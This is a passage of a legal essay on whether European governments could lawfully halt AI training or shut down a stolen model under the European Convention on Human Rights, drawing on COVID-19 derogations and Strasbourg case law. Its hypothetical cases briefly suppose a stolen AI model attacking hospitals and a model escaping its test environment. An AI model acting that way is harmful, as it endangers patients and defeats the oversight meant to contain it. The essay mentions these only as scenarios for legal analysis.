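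The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at a data company, notes that Article 55 contains no "red button". But Article 93 lets the European Commission (the EU's executive, not the former Commission in Strasbourg) require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The act largely exempts research and development before a model's release, so the Commission would struggle to use it to stop a training run.

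| Power | Status in late 2026 | Case A (stolen model running in data centres) | Case B (training run not yet begun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations | In force | Probably usable | Doubtful |
| Directions under the UK Cyber Bill | Before Parliament | Probably usable | Doubtful, since the threat must be imminent |
| UK "last-resort" shutdown | Government opposes it | Written for this | Not usable without a compromise of networks |
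| UK superintelligence ban | Private member's bill | Only if the model met the definition | Possibly, through limits on precursors |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Little use, since the developer cannot recall stolen copies | Could block release but probably not training |

The British government could not easily rely on its lack of ordinary powers, because it had itself declined them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in September 2025 that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. No Article 15 judgment has penalised a government for leaving such a gap, but a court might treat the choice as evidence that the government had not thought the powers necessary.

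A derogation would not fill the gap either, because ministers would still need a domestic law authorising the order. In Case B, parliament has six weeks to pass one, and the British parliament passed its much longer terrorism law of 2001 in less time. An ordinary act could provide for a six-month halt, inspections and a fast appeal, and could require the company to show certain safeguards before it resumed. The government would then have to explain what a derogation would achieve that this act could not. The case for derogating looks stronger if the company brings the start of training forward to next week.

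### Whether stopping at home would reduce the danger

When the British government rejected the kill switch in September 2026, LBC reported its spokesperson as saying that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Later that year the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the same argument about legislation. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* quotes him as saying that the most advanced work happens in the United States and then, some time later, in China, so no single country can legislate for it.

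If a halt moves the same training run to another country, it restricts people's rights and leaves the danger much as it was. This is a serious objection to any halt that depends on a derogation. In *A. and Others*, it counted against Britain that a suspected terrorist could leave for France and continue plotting there.

The objection is weakest when the state hosts the laboratory or the computers. In Case B the company plans to train its model in a domestic data centre, and an order would stop that run. Britain also has a little more control than the objection implies. Smith writes that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, but Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London. The British government could give orders to many of its researchers, even if it could not control all the computers they use.

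A halt can reduce the danger without removing it. Suppose that a foreign company will train a similar system in the same months as the company in Case B, and that each system has an independent one-in-twenty chance of causing disaster. A halt would lower the chance of at least one disaster from 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) to 5%, removing about half the danger. With five such foreign companies, it would lower the chance only from 26.5% to 22.6%, removing about a seventh. These figures leave out how people would respond to the halt. The benefit could disappear if engineers moved abroad or foreign companies sped up to take the customers, but it would grow if foreign governments followed the example.

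The second reply is that states can act together. In the Swiss climate case, the Court rejected a similar excuse, that one country's emissions were too small a share of the total to matter. It was enough that a state's measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm. That ruling was about a state's duty to protect people, and a government that wants to suspend rights should have to show more. But a halt agreed by several countries would be much easier to call strictly required than the same halt by one country. In Case B, even a promise by the main foreign developers to pause at the same time would help.

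The third reply is that a government may protect its own territory even if it cannot stop an attack elsewhere. This reply works best in Case A. Only about a third of the copies run in the country, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Still, shutting those copies down would immediately deprive the attacker of about a third of its machines and give engineers time to repair the hospitals. The order would also have to be technically possible. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. If the data centres cannot tell the stolen model from their customers' other software, a minister might be tempted to shut the centres down entirely, which would also cut off customers that probably include hospitals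 and banks.

In Case C the British objection applies almost in full, because the development is abroad and preventing people at home from using the companies' systems would do little to slow it. Withholding computing power or equipment might matter more, if foreign companies could not easily buy it elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government already restricts their export through ordinary licensing. A country that sells nothing so scarce would have little influence. The order to block and log internet traffic is the hardest measure to defend, because it would affect everybody who uses the internet and would not protect them from a system that had escaped and no longer used the companies' services.

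Cutting off foreign models can also make a country less safe. Smith notes that researchers using OpenAI tools found a weakness in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Reynolds gave the same reason for not forcing companies to submit to tests. A court would have to weigh this loss against the benefit of the ban, and a government that had not considered it would look careless.

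### Foreign companies, foreign staff and hidden motives

In *A. and Others*, the Court rejected a measure that targeted people by nationality although the threat had nothing to do with nationality. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the British authorities interned only suspected republicans until early 1973, although loyalist groups in Northern Ireland were also killing people. The Court found no discrimination there, because republican violence was on a far larger scale at the time and the authorities could more easily take loyalists to an ordinary criminal court.

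A government in Case B may therefore single out the most dangerous company if it can show why that company is different. The halt it wants, however, covers all training above a stated amount of computing power. That avoids the charge of unfairly targeting one company, but companies with clean records would also have to stop, and they could ask why inspections were not enough for them. The government would need evidence that the danger came from the size of the training run, whoever carried it out.

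A halt that covered only foreign-owned companies would probably fail unless the government could link foreign ownership to the danger. In Case C no domestic company is building comparable systems, so a ban would affect only foreign ones even if its text didn't mention nationality. The government should base the ban on missing safeguards and apply it to domestic companies as well. If a domestic company later took the same risks and the government left it alone, the foreign companies could use the argument that won the detainees their case in 2009.

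Measures against foreign staff would be at least as hard to justify. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models covered even the company's own foreign employees, yet the method of bypassing the safeguards that prompted it would presumably have worked just as well for an American. Perez reports that Anthropic also objected that other public models had similar abilities. The United States is not a party to the Convention, but a European government that copied the order would be asked about both points. It might argue that foreign intelligence services can put pressure on their own citizens. That is a real risk in some laboratories, but security vetting of individuals would deal with it with less burden on everyone else.

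Judges would also have to consider whether a halt was really industrial policy. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes the head of Civo, a British cloud company, who welcomed the kill switch but wanted ministers to pair it with a buying policy that favours British technology. Ministers have to be more careful than companies about saying such things, and Reynolds listed "sovereign capability" with British companies among the government's answers to AI risk. The government's amendments to the Cyber Bill would also create a separate regime for high-risk vendors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. However, MPs rejected a clause that would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, partly by supporting domestic products. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* gives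 the vote as 255 to 77.

Article 18 of the Convention forbids governments from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. In *Kavala*, the Court found that Türkiye had breached it. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the Court addressed mixed motives. The Georgian authorities had a legitimate reason to detain a former prime minister, but later took him from his cell at night to press him for information about other matters. The Court held that a hidden purpose breaches Article 18 if it is predominant, and that judges may infer it from the circumstances.

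Companies have found this hard to prove. The Russian oil company Yukos persuaded the Court in 2011 that the state had collected its tax debts disproportionately fast, but not that the real aim was to destroy the company and take its assets. An AI company would do better to look for signs of an improper aim in the design of the halt. If the computing threshold were just above what the largest domestic company planned to use, a judge would want to know who had suggested it. Exemptions for domestic companies would need a safety reason. It would also be suspicious if officials had consulted the company's domestic rivals but not its engineers, or if the halt ended when a domestic product was ready rather than when inspectors had finished their tests.

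Almost any halt on a competitor will benefit some domestic company, so the benefit alone does not prove that the government ordered the halt for that reason. In Case B, the government's best defence against that charge is the testing institute's estimate, provided the institute wrote it before anyone proposed a halt.

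## Why most states did not derogate during COVID-19

In spring 2020, governments across Europe closed schools, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home in response to COVID-19. Only ten of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe derogated from the Convention, and many of the others imposed much the same restrictions without doing so. The pandemic is therefore the best evidence of how governments choose when they could plausibly either derogate or not, as a government ordering an AI halt probably could.

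### The ten notices

Ten states derogated during the pandemic. The Council of Europe noted in its 2022 study that so many states had never before derogated for more or less the same reason. Nine of the notices reached Strasbourg between mid-March and 6 April 2020, according to Sean Molloy's list in *Covid-19 and Derogations Before the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2020). San Marino's followed later in April.

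The dates and most of the rights listed below come from the Council of Europe. For Albania, Armenia and Romania, the table also draws on Jovičić (2020), *COVID-19 restrictions on human rights in the light of the case-law*.

| State | Derogation in force | Rights listed or affected |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | March–June 2020 | Private life, assembly, property, education, movement |
| Armenia | March–September 2020 | Measures limited movement, assembly, property and the press |
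| Estonia | March–May 2020 | Liberty, fair trial, private life, assembly, property, education, movement |
| Georgia | March 2020–January 2023, as last notified | The same seven as Estonia |
| Latvia | March–June 2020, December 2020–April 2021, October–November 2021 | Assembly, education, movement; private life in the first notice only |
| Moldova | March–May 2020, April 2021 | Assembly, education, movement |
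| North Macedonia | April–June 2020 | Private life, assembly, education, movement |
| Romania | March–May 2020 | Private life, assembly, property, education, movement |
| San Marino | April–July 2020 | The Council of Europe records none by name |
| Serbia | April–October 2020 | Only "certain obligations" |

Most of these derogations lasted between two and six months. Only Estonia and Georgia listed the rights to liberty and a fair trial, the rights for which a derogation makes the biggest difference. The others mainly listed rights that governments can restrict to protect health without derogating. Armenia obliged the media to report only official information, and Romania blocked what it called fake news about the virus, but no COVID-19 notice recorded by the Council of Europe named the article on freedom of expression.

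San Marino is the only western European state in the table. Three of the ten derogating states (Estonia, Latvia and Romania) belonged to the European Union, which then had 27 members. The other seven were among the 20 Council of Europe states outside the Union. The derogation rate was 11% inside the Union and 35% outside it, though all the countries faced the same disease.

Fewer governments chose to derogate as the pandemic went on. When infections rose again, only Latvia and Moldova sent new notices, while Georgia extended its first derogation. Estonia considered a second derogation in March 2021 but decided against it because it had not declared a state of emergency. Estonian officials seem to have linked derogation to a domestic state of emergency, although the Convention does not link the two.

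### The advice from Strasbourg

On 16 March 2020, before many governments had decided whether to derogate, the Council of Europe's Director of Legal Advice circulated a memorandum advising that they would probably not need to. The Director, whose office handles derogation notices, accepted that the disease seemed serious enough to count as an emergency threatening the life of the nation, as Article 15 requires. But the Director advised that the Convention's usual clauses allowing restrictions to protect health "should in many cases be sufficient", and that only exceptional national measures might require more.

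Other Council of Europe bodies gave similar advice later that year. The Parliamentary Assembly recommended that governments first exhaust their ordinary law, then turn to emergency measures that still comply with the Convention, and derogate only as a last resort. The Venice Commission, however, saw advantages in both choices. It thought that not derogating could show that a crisis was manageable without exceptional powers, while derogating could make clear that certain measures were exceptional and would not become the normal law.

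### What the governments said

Lithuania relied on the memorandum most directly. Its foreign and justice ministries assessed how the lockdown affected human rights and concluded that no measure went beyond what the relevant articles permitted. Lithuania had not declared a state of emergency either, but it told the Council of Europe that this had not settled whether to derogate.

Belgium reached the same conclusion about its limits on assembly, movement and education, which it considered necessary and proportionate to the risk. It added that the Council of Ministers had deliberated on all of them.

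Poland's foreign ministry worked out a procedure that would have let the cabinet derogate quickly. The government's lawyer for Strasbourg cases then consulted the ministries in charge of the restrictions, which saw no urgent need to derogate. Poland had declared a "state of epidemiological threat" and later a "state of epidemic", both milder than a constitutional state of emergency, and believed these gave it enough power.

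Switzerland seems to have spent the least time on the question. Officials from the departments of foreign affairs and justice discussed it and all agreed that the Convention allowed the bans on gatherings and the closure of shops without a derogation. They took no formal decision. Two years later, judges at the European Court of Human Rights disagreed with them about the ban on gatherings.

France has more experience of derogating and a more thorough procedure, in which foreign ministry lawyers assess each set of emergency measures before the ministries meet to choose between the options. During the pandemic, it explained that it had chosen to respect human rights fully by keeping its response as proportionate as possible. This does little more than restate its choice not to derogate. France gave a more useful explanation during the 2005 riots, when it declared a state of emergency without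 derogating but wrote to the Secretary General to describe the measures and explain why it thought Article 15 unnecessary.

The Czech government disagreed internally over whether to derogate. Its Commissioner for Human Rights thought a derogation might be advisable because it would give the country a wider margin of appreciation. The Commissioner pointed out that other eastern European states had derogated over less stringent measures, and that a notice would signal that emergency standards should apply to the Czech restrictions instead of normal ones.

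After consulting other governments and international organisations, the foreign ministry disagreed. It answered that the measures affected only rights that a state may properly restrict, and that most EU members had reached the same view with the support of the Council of Europe's secretariat. It also thought it important for the country to be seen to respect its international commitments fully.

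The last of these reasons is about reputation, and the second is partly about staying in line with other EU states. The ministry's only answer to the commissioner's point about signalling was to prefer the opposite signal. The Czech authorities later admitted that their assessment of the effect on human rights had been "very light" and had produced no analytical document. They thought it would probably be wise to review how they make such decisions.

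Estonia and Latvia did derogate, because both doubted that the limitation clauses covered general restrictions that took no account of individual circumstances. The Court's earlier health cases concerned particular people. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), for example, it found that Sweden should have tried less severe measures before confining a man with HIV. Estonia was closing off whole islands to keep the virus from spreading to the mainland, and the case law did not settle whether that was an ordinary restriction. Estonia also noted that the articles on education and fair trial contain no exception for health. Latvia also worried that justifying such measures under the limitation clauses would stretch those clauses beyond their purpose.

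These explanations come from governments, more than two years after the event, and governments rarely admit to careless decisions. Only 28 states answered the Council of Europe's questions. Germany, Hungary, Sweden and six of the ten states that derogated did not. There is therefore better evidence on why some states chose not to derogate than on why others derogated.

### The dispute over whether to derogate

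Legal scholars publicly debated the same question. Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou, a law professor at Liverpool, opened the debate on the blog Strasbourg Observers on 27 March 2020. Alan Greene, already well known for warning that emergency powers can become normal, replied there five days later. They agreed that the pandemic was an emergency within the meaning of Article 15.

Dzehtsiarou (2020) thought that a derogation would change very little. Articles 8 to 11 already allowed restrictions to protect health, and a pandemic on this scale would justify severe ones. Article 5 might apply to people whom the state confined strictly to their homes, but it expressly permits detention to prevent the spread of infectious diseases. A derogation might make the Court's review slightly less strict, but it could not justify a law that gave the executive unlimited powers. The one exception he made was the right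 to a fair trial, where a derogation could help if courts stopped working or sat in private. He weighed these small gains against the fact that a state that derogates signals to the public that it is about to start limiting their rights.

Others feared that derogating would encourage abuse. Some members of the European Parliament and a spokesperson for the Council of Europe had expressed concern about invoking Article 15, and Molloy recalls an older worry that frequent derogation would devalue the Convention's rights.

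Greene (2020) argued that the pandemic was as close to an "ideal state of emergency" as anyone was likely to see, because the threat was so plain. He expected judges to be reluctant to condemn lockdowns whether or not a state had derogated. If a state had derogated, judges could approve its measures as a response to exceptional circumstances; otherwise, they would have to interpret the ordinary meaning of the rights as permitting lockdowns, and that interpretation would remain after the pandemic.

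His main example was the right to liberty. A court reviewing a lockdown could easily avoid finding a violation by deciding either that keeping people at home does not deprive them of liberty, or that the exception for infectious diseases covers healthy people. The second reading would make that exception the only ground for detention in Article 5 that does not depend on what a person has done or what kind of person they are. A government could later rely on either ruling to justify measures against terrorism, where the danger is easier to exaggerate. The loss of protection would be greatest in the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Neither has ratified the protocol on freedom of movement, so people there who cannot rely on Article 5 have no separate Convention right to move about.

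Later practice supports Greene's worry but casts doubt on his remedy. France ended its terrorism derogation in 2017 because it had written the emergency measures into ordinary law, so the derogation had not confined them to the emergency. Greene conceded in 2020 that this often happens. Georgia's COVID-19 derogation was to last more than two and a half years, so it was not a short exception either. Latvia is a better example for him, since it listed fewer rights in its later notices.

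A more philosophical argument against derogating concerns fairness between people. Lockdowns were much harder on some groups than on others. Disabled people lost physiotherapy and home care, and children lost school. The words "necessary in a democratic society" in the limitation clauses let a court ask whether it is fair to place so heavy a burden on one group for everyone's benefit. The "strictly required" test in Article 15 focuses on whether the emergency called for the measure at all, and in most derogation cases the Court has considered only that. On this view, derogating lets a state avoid the question of fairness.

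There is a difference, but it is probably small. The Court considered fairness between groups in *A. and Others*, and the British government lost on that point. Because the Court considers Article 15 last, the harder question comes up even when a state has derogated.

### Who derogated, and why

In *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, Comstock (2026) statistically analysed daily data on derogations from the UN Covenant in 190 countries from January 2020 to February 2021. During that period, 23 states sent 102 notices. She compared the dates of these notices with each country's infections, deaths and protests, its laws and institutions, and the public statements of the World Health Organization (WHO).

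The number of cases and deaths in a state made no significant difference to whether it derogated, and neither did protests. The strongest predictors were a previous derogation, which roughly doubled the likelihood, and a civil-law legal system. On timing, a new WHO statement raised the chance of a derogation by about 30%, and every additional thousand deaths worldwide raised it by about 12%. Comstock concludes that governments judged the danger by the WHO's statements and the global situation.

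The European figures fit the finding about past behaviour. Nine of the 47 states had derogated from the Convention before 2020, and three of them (33%), Albania, Armenia and Georgia, did so again over COVID-19. Of the 38 that had never derogated, seven (18%) did so over COVID-19. The gap would have disappeared if two or three states had decided differently.

The finding about the WHO is harder to apply. The WHO's statements and the lockdowns were both most frequent in the early months. Governments send derogation notices when they impose restrictions, so notices and WHO statements would have risen and fallen together even if the statements had no influence. The finding also cannot explain why European states differed. Estonia and Lithuania received the same warnings on the same days, but only Estonia derogated. Comstock found no clear link between the public's confidence in the WHO and a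 state's decision whether to derogate. Guatemala had one of the lowest levels of confidence in her sample and sent the most notices.

Domestic legal practice seems a better explanation. Comstock cites research showing that many derogating states referred to emergency provisions in their own constitutions, and may have regarded the notice as the next step in a domestic procedure. Moldovan law requires the government to inform the Secretary General within three days of declaring a state of emergency. Finland's emergency legislation, by contrast, allows derogation only in the gravest military crises. In countries like these, lawmakers had largely settled whether to derogate before the pandemic.

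### A lockdown that was not a detention

The first important ruling came in a case from Romania, one of the ten states that derogated. Cristian Terheş, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, spent 52 days under a lockdown that allowed people to leave home only for listed reasons, such as work, shopping, medical care or brief exercise, and required them to carry a document stating why. He had no symptoms and no known contact with the virus. He asked a Bucharest court to release him from what he called administrative detention, but the court scheduled its first hearing for after the lockdown had ended.

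In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), Terheş complained to the European Court of Human Rights only that the lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The seven judges rejected the case unanimously, as the German broadcaster DW reported. They held that the restrictions were not severe enough to amount to a deprivation of liberty. The authorities had not monitored him individually, and he did not claim to have lived in a cramped space or without any social contact. He had also told the Court little about how the lockdown had affected him. Since Article 5 did not apply, the Court did not examine Romania's derogation, which concerned freedom of movement.

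Greene had predicted this way out a year earlier. In June 2021 he complained on Strasbourg Observers that the judges had compared the lockdown with a vague idea of house arrest, when they should have considered all its features, including its lack of safeguards and its application to everyone regardless of infection.

But *Terheş* also exposes a weakness in his argument. Romania had derogated, and the Court still read Article 5 narrowly. It would have started with the meaning of liberty even if Romania had named Article 5 in its notice, because it always interprets the right before considering the derogation. A derogation can keep emergency measures separate from ordinary law only if the judges first find that those measures breach an ordinary right. If they are unwilling to do so, the notice has no effect on the precedent they set.

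### The Geneva trade unions

Switzerland came closest to facing legal consequences for its decision not to derogate. From 17 March 2020 it banned all public and private gatherings, with a penalty of up to three years in prison for organising one. Earlier rules had let local authorities make exceptions for political events, but the government removed that provision. An association of Geneva trade unions, which said it took part in dozens of gatherings a year, cancelled its 1 May demonstration and complained to Strasbourg. Political gatherings became lawful again on 6 June.

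In *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2022), a seven-judge Chamber of the Court found that Switzerland's COVID-19 ban on public events had violated freedom of assembly. The vote was four to three, according to the Court's press release, *General anti-COVID measures prohibiting public events for a lengthy period* (2022). The majority objected to how general and how long the ban was, to the severity of the penalties, and to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's failure to examine the merits of any appeal during the lockdown. They held that such a drastic measure needed strong justification and particularly rigorous review by the courts. Switzerland had not used Article 15, according to the judgment's headnote.

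The Swiss case is the best evidence that a state can lose something by not derogating. With a notice, the Swiss government could have argued that the ban was strictly required even if it went beyond what the limitation clause allows. It might still have lost. The judges objected partly because no court had properly reviewed the ban, and a lack of safeguards also counts heavily under Article 15, as it did against Turkey in *Aksoy*. A notice would not have shortened the ban or softened the penalties. It could have helped the government only by persuading one of the four judges in the majority that the emergency justified the ban, the penalties and the lack of proper court review.

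The Swiss government had the case referred to the Grand Chamber, so the Chamber's judgment in the association's favour never became final. On 27 November 2023, in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2023), the Grand Chamber declared the complaint inadmissible, with five judges dissenting. The association had withdrawn its request for permission to demonstrate and had not gone to the Swiss courts. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the case, it could have appealed against a refusal and asked the Swiss courts to rule on whether the ban was constitutional. The Grand Chamber thought it especially important in such an unprecedented situation to let national authorities weigh the competing interests first.

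It is still unsettled whether the Swiss ban was lawful. A Chamber of the Court found by one vote that it was not, but that judgment has no legal force. The Grand Chamber did not decide the question because the applicant had not first given the national courts a fair chance to do so. Any government that bans an activity in an emergency can expect the same requirement to help it, whether or not it derogates.

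### Later cases

Several complaints since then have concerned bans on worship. Ján Figeľ, a former EU commissioner and a Catholic who attended church at least three times a week, challenged the total ban on religious services that Slovakia imposed in 2021. Law & Religion UK's *Freedom of worship, COVID-19 and actio popularis* (2025) notes that the country's bishops had themselves suspended public services after the ban. Slovakia had not derogated, but this did it no harm. CNE.news' *European court does not condemn pandemic worship ban* reports that the Court rejected Figeľ's complaint in 2025 because he had not shown that he was personally a victim of a violation.

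*Chirilă v. Romania* (2023) could be more revealing. It concerns a ban on collective worship from 16 March to 14 May 2020, a period that included Easter. The European Centre for Law and Justice (ECLJ), a Christian legal group that intervened in the case, points out that it differs from the Greek and Slovak cases because Romania had derogated. The case was still pending in late 2023. The derogation may not help the government much, because Romania's notice enclosed the decree declaring the state of emergency, which lists the rights it restricts, including movement, assembly and property, but not religion. A court that found a violation of freedom of religion might therefore hold that the derogation did not cover it.

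Serbia's notice is the vaguest of the ten. The Court could decide whether such a notice is specific enough in *Pešić v. Serbia*, a complaint about Serbia's restrictions on movement. Stoyanova (2024) lists it among the cases in which the Court has asked a government to respond. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey*, the Court hinted that it might have considered an objection to Turkey's notice, which did not specify the rights affected, if either side had raised one.

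No published ruling appears to have decided whether any of the ten COVID-19 derogations was valid, or to have held that a state should have derogated but did not. Molloy predicted in April 2020 that the Court would defer widely to governments and mostly rule in their favour, as it had in cases about Northern Ireland. Governments have mostly won, but usually because the Court found the complaint inadmissible before considering how far to defer to them in an emergency.

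### What a government stood to gain

Derogating in 2020 gave a state a second legal defence, but no state is known to have needed it so far. Most pandemic measures affected rights that governments can already limit to protect health. The Court did not treat lockdowns as deprivations of liberty under Article 5, and it dismissed many of the remaining complaints on procedural grounds. The wider margin of appreciation that the Czech commissioner hoped for was also partly available without a derogation notice. Derogating would have made more sense for a government that wanted to detain people or close its courts, as Dzehtsiarou acknowledged, but few did.

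Derogating had immediate political drawbacks. A state that filed a notice told voters and other governments that it might be about to breach a human rights treaty. It also put itself in a minority, since by late March 2020 most EU states had not derogated. Ministers seem to have avoided derogating because they expected embarrassment, but the ten states that did derogate do not appear to have suffered much for it. The Council of Europe described the short derogations with approval, as a sign that states understood their exceptional nature.

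Governments with worse intentions had even less reason to derogate. The Hungarian emergency law that alarmed Greene in 2020 let the authorities prosecute journalists for causing panic or spreading false news. Hungary did not derogate, so Article 15 did not require it to tell the Secretary General what it was doing, why, or when it would stop.

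## Which rights a halt would restrict and whether derogation would be needed

Most governments managed without a derogation in 2020 because their measures mainly restricted rights that already have limitation clauses. A halt on AI would combine several measures, some of which would restrict rights that have no such clause. The table covers nine measures that a government might want. Its last column is a prediction based on cases about other industries and emergencies, and it assumes that the danger is serious and that a clear law authorises the measure.

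| Measure | Main right | Limitation clause | Would ordinary limits be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Property | Yes | Probably, if the order is temporary |
| Closing a data centre | Property | Yes | Probably for a short closure; a permanent one may require compensation |
| Seizing chips or model weights | Property | Yes | Probably for safekeeping; destroying them is much harder to justify |
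| Banning publication of research | Expression | Yes | Yes for dangerous details, doubtful for a whole field |
| Cutting access to a model | Property, expression | Yes | Probably, if people can use similar models |
| Monitoring researchers | Private life | Yes | Yes, with an independent check |
| Restricting researchers' travel | Movement | Yes | Only briefly and for individual reasons |
| Detaining researchers | Liberty | No | Only on the listed grounds, such as suspicion of an offence |
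| Removing court review | Fair trial | No | No, though some delay and secrecy are possible |

### Orders to companies

The property protocol is the only part of the Convention that expressly protects companies as well as people, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026), written by the Court's staff. Foreign companies can also complain to the Court. Rambus, an American technology company, did so over patent proceedings, and an American or Chinese AI developer could do so over a European halt, unless it was in effect a government body. Switzerland and Monaco have not ratified the protocol, so companies cannot rely on it against them.

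The Court treats almost any business asset with economic value as a possession, including equipment, licences, patents, copyright and the goodwill of customers. Chips clearly qualify. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and which determine its behaviour, almost certainly do too. Profits from a model that nobody has trained yet do not, because the Court protects future income only once a company has earned it or somebody definitely owes it.

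In Case B, the company could therefore complain that its data centre stood idle, but not that it had lost the revenue it hoped for. In *Pannon Plakát Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2022), a new law forced advertising companies to remove their roadside billboards. The Court accepted that the law had interfered with their property, even though they still owned the billboards and could sell them for parts.

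The protocol sets a stricter rule for taking property than for controlling its use. A state that takes property normally has to pay compensation. To control the use of property, a state may enforce "such laws as it deems necessary" in the general interest, and the Court then asks whether the state has struck a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. An order to stop a training run for six months would fall under the rule on controlling use.

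The Court accepted a similar order in *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018), which concerned a temporary ban on fishing for young mussels. It noted that the company worked in a heavily regulated business and should have foreseen new environmental rules. AI developers are much less regulated, but they would find it hard to argue that a halt was unforeseeable, since many of their own employees have publicly asked for ways to slow the work down.

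Permanent measures are riskier. After Hungary turned tobacco sales into a state monopoly in 2012, a family grocery lost the tobacco licence it had held since 1994. In *Vekony v Hungary* (2015) the Court found a violation because the family had received no compensation. But it rejected a complaint from a British gun dealer that had lost its customers when Parliament tightened the law on firearms. Public safety explains much of the difference, and a government would argue that dangerous AI is more like guns than tobacco. It could add that national security widens its margin of appreciation, as the Court recognised in a 2023 case about Lithuania's refusal to let two companies build a data centre.

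The scale of a seizure could make it disproportionate. In *Džinić v. Croatia* (2016), the authorities froze property worth almost ten times what the suspect might have gained from his alleged crimes, and the Court found this disproportionate. Taking every chip a company owns to stop one training run would invite the same criticism. Deleting a model's weights would be even harder to defend, because the company would lose the months of computing that produced them. The government could usually achieve as much by sealing the weights in a secure store until a court ruled.

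### Researchers' publications, privacy and travel

Governments may restrict expression to protect national security and prevent crime, among other aims. A ban on publishing the exact method by which a model escaped its test environment would probably be permitted. A ban on all papers about training large models would also stop work that makes models safer, and the government would struggle to show that such a broad ban was necessary.

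A publication ban must also be able to achieve its purpose. After the death of a former French president, a French court banned a book containing his medical secrets. In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004) the Court held that France could not keep the ban in place once the information was on the internet. If engineers elsewhere have already posted the methods the government in Case B wants to keep secret, the ban will restrict the company's researchers without protecting anybody.

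The ban would need an exception for people who want to warn the public. The European Court of Human Rights' 2023 guide on Article 15 notes that an emergency must not serve as a pretext for limiting political debate. An engineer who says publicly that the halt is a mistake, or that the government is hiding how bad the tests were, is taking part in that debate.

Monitoring researchers at work interferes with their private life, but it is probably easier to justify than most governments expect. When such measures breach the Convention, the usual reason is a lack of safeguards. In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026) the Court found a violation because tax authorities had obtained people's bank records without review by a judge or other independent body. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002) it ruled against France because competition inspectors could search company premises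 without a judge's authorisation and decide the number and scope of the searches themselves. The inspectors in Case B would therefore need a written mandate and oversight from outside their agency. The warrantless searches in Case A could be reasonable for a few hours while the agents are attacking hospitals, if a judge reviewed them soon afterwards.

Travel restrictions on AI researchers can be hard to justify. The protocol on freedom of movement lets a state restrict the right to leave for reasons of national security. But in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) the Court ruled against Russia for banning a man who had worked on rockets from travelling abroad, partly because he could have passed on secrets without leaving the country. An AI researcher could likewise send weights or code abroad without travelling. A short ban might still be justified for a named person who was about to join a foreign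 laboratory, since the laboratory would gain the person's skill as well as any files.

### Detention and access to a court

Jovičić observes that past derogations mainly concerned the right to liberty, and a government planning a halt would also have reason to consider that right first. It could detain some people without derogating. If parliament made it a crime to continue a forbidden training run, the police could arrest anyone they reasonably suspected of doing so and bring that person promptly before a judge. Article 5 also allows detention for disobeying a lawful court order, so a judge might be able to jail an engineer who defied an order to help shut down a system.

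Article 5 would not let the government detain researchers on the ground that they know how to build something dangerous and might do it. That would be internment, which would need a derogation, as would the seven-day detention planned in Case A.

A company's challenge to a halt would come under Article 6, because the order affects its property. Article 6 has no limitation clause, but the Court tolerates some restrictions. In *A. and Others* the United Kingdom had not derogated from the right to challenge detention in court, yet the Court accepted that the government could keep some evidence secret, provided detainees learned enough about the allegations to answer them. The Court can also excuse delay. Mehmet Hasan Altan, the Turkish professor, waited more than fourteen months for the Constitutional Court to rule on his detention, and the Strasbourg Court accepted this because the emergency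 had greatly increased that court's caseload.

Even a derogation would probably not justify removing court review altogether. In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the Swiss courts had declined to examine the confiscation of a company's assets because it carried out United Nations sanctions. The Court found a violation of Article 6. Its guide on Article 15 also records the principle that, even in an emergency, a state may not withdraw a whole range of civil claims from the courts without restraint or control by the Court. A government that feared a company would delay its halt through litigation could instead let the order take effect at once, set a deadline of a few weeks for the court's decision, and show sensitive test results to the judges in private.

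### When the law does not authorise the halt

Judges ask whether the law allowed a measure before they consider whether it was necessary. The law must be public, precise enough for people to foresee how officials will use it, and protect them against arbitrary decisions. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a college had monitored an employee's emails and telephone calls. The British government relied on a statute that let colleges do "anything necessary or expedient" to provide education, but the Court held that the statute was too general. An act empowering a minister to do anything necessary to prevent harm from AI would have the same defect.

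A derogation does not fix this, nor does it give ministers a power they lack. The Court checks lawfulness again under Article 15. In *Mehmet Hasan Altan* it held that detention without a lawful basis could not be strictly required by the situation. Otherwise, a government could use an emergency to escape its own parliament's laws as well as the Convention.

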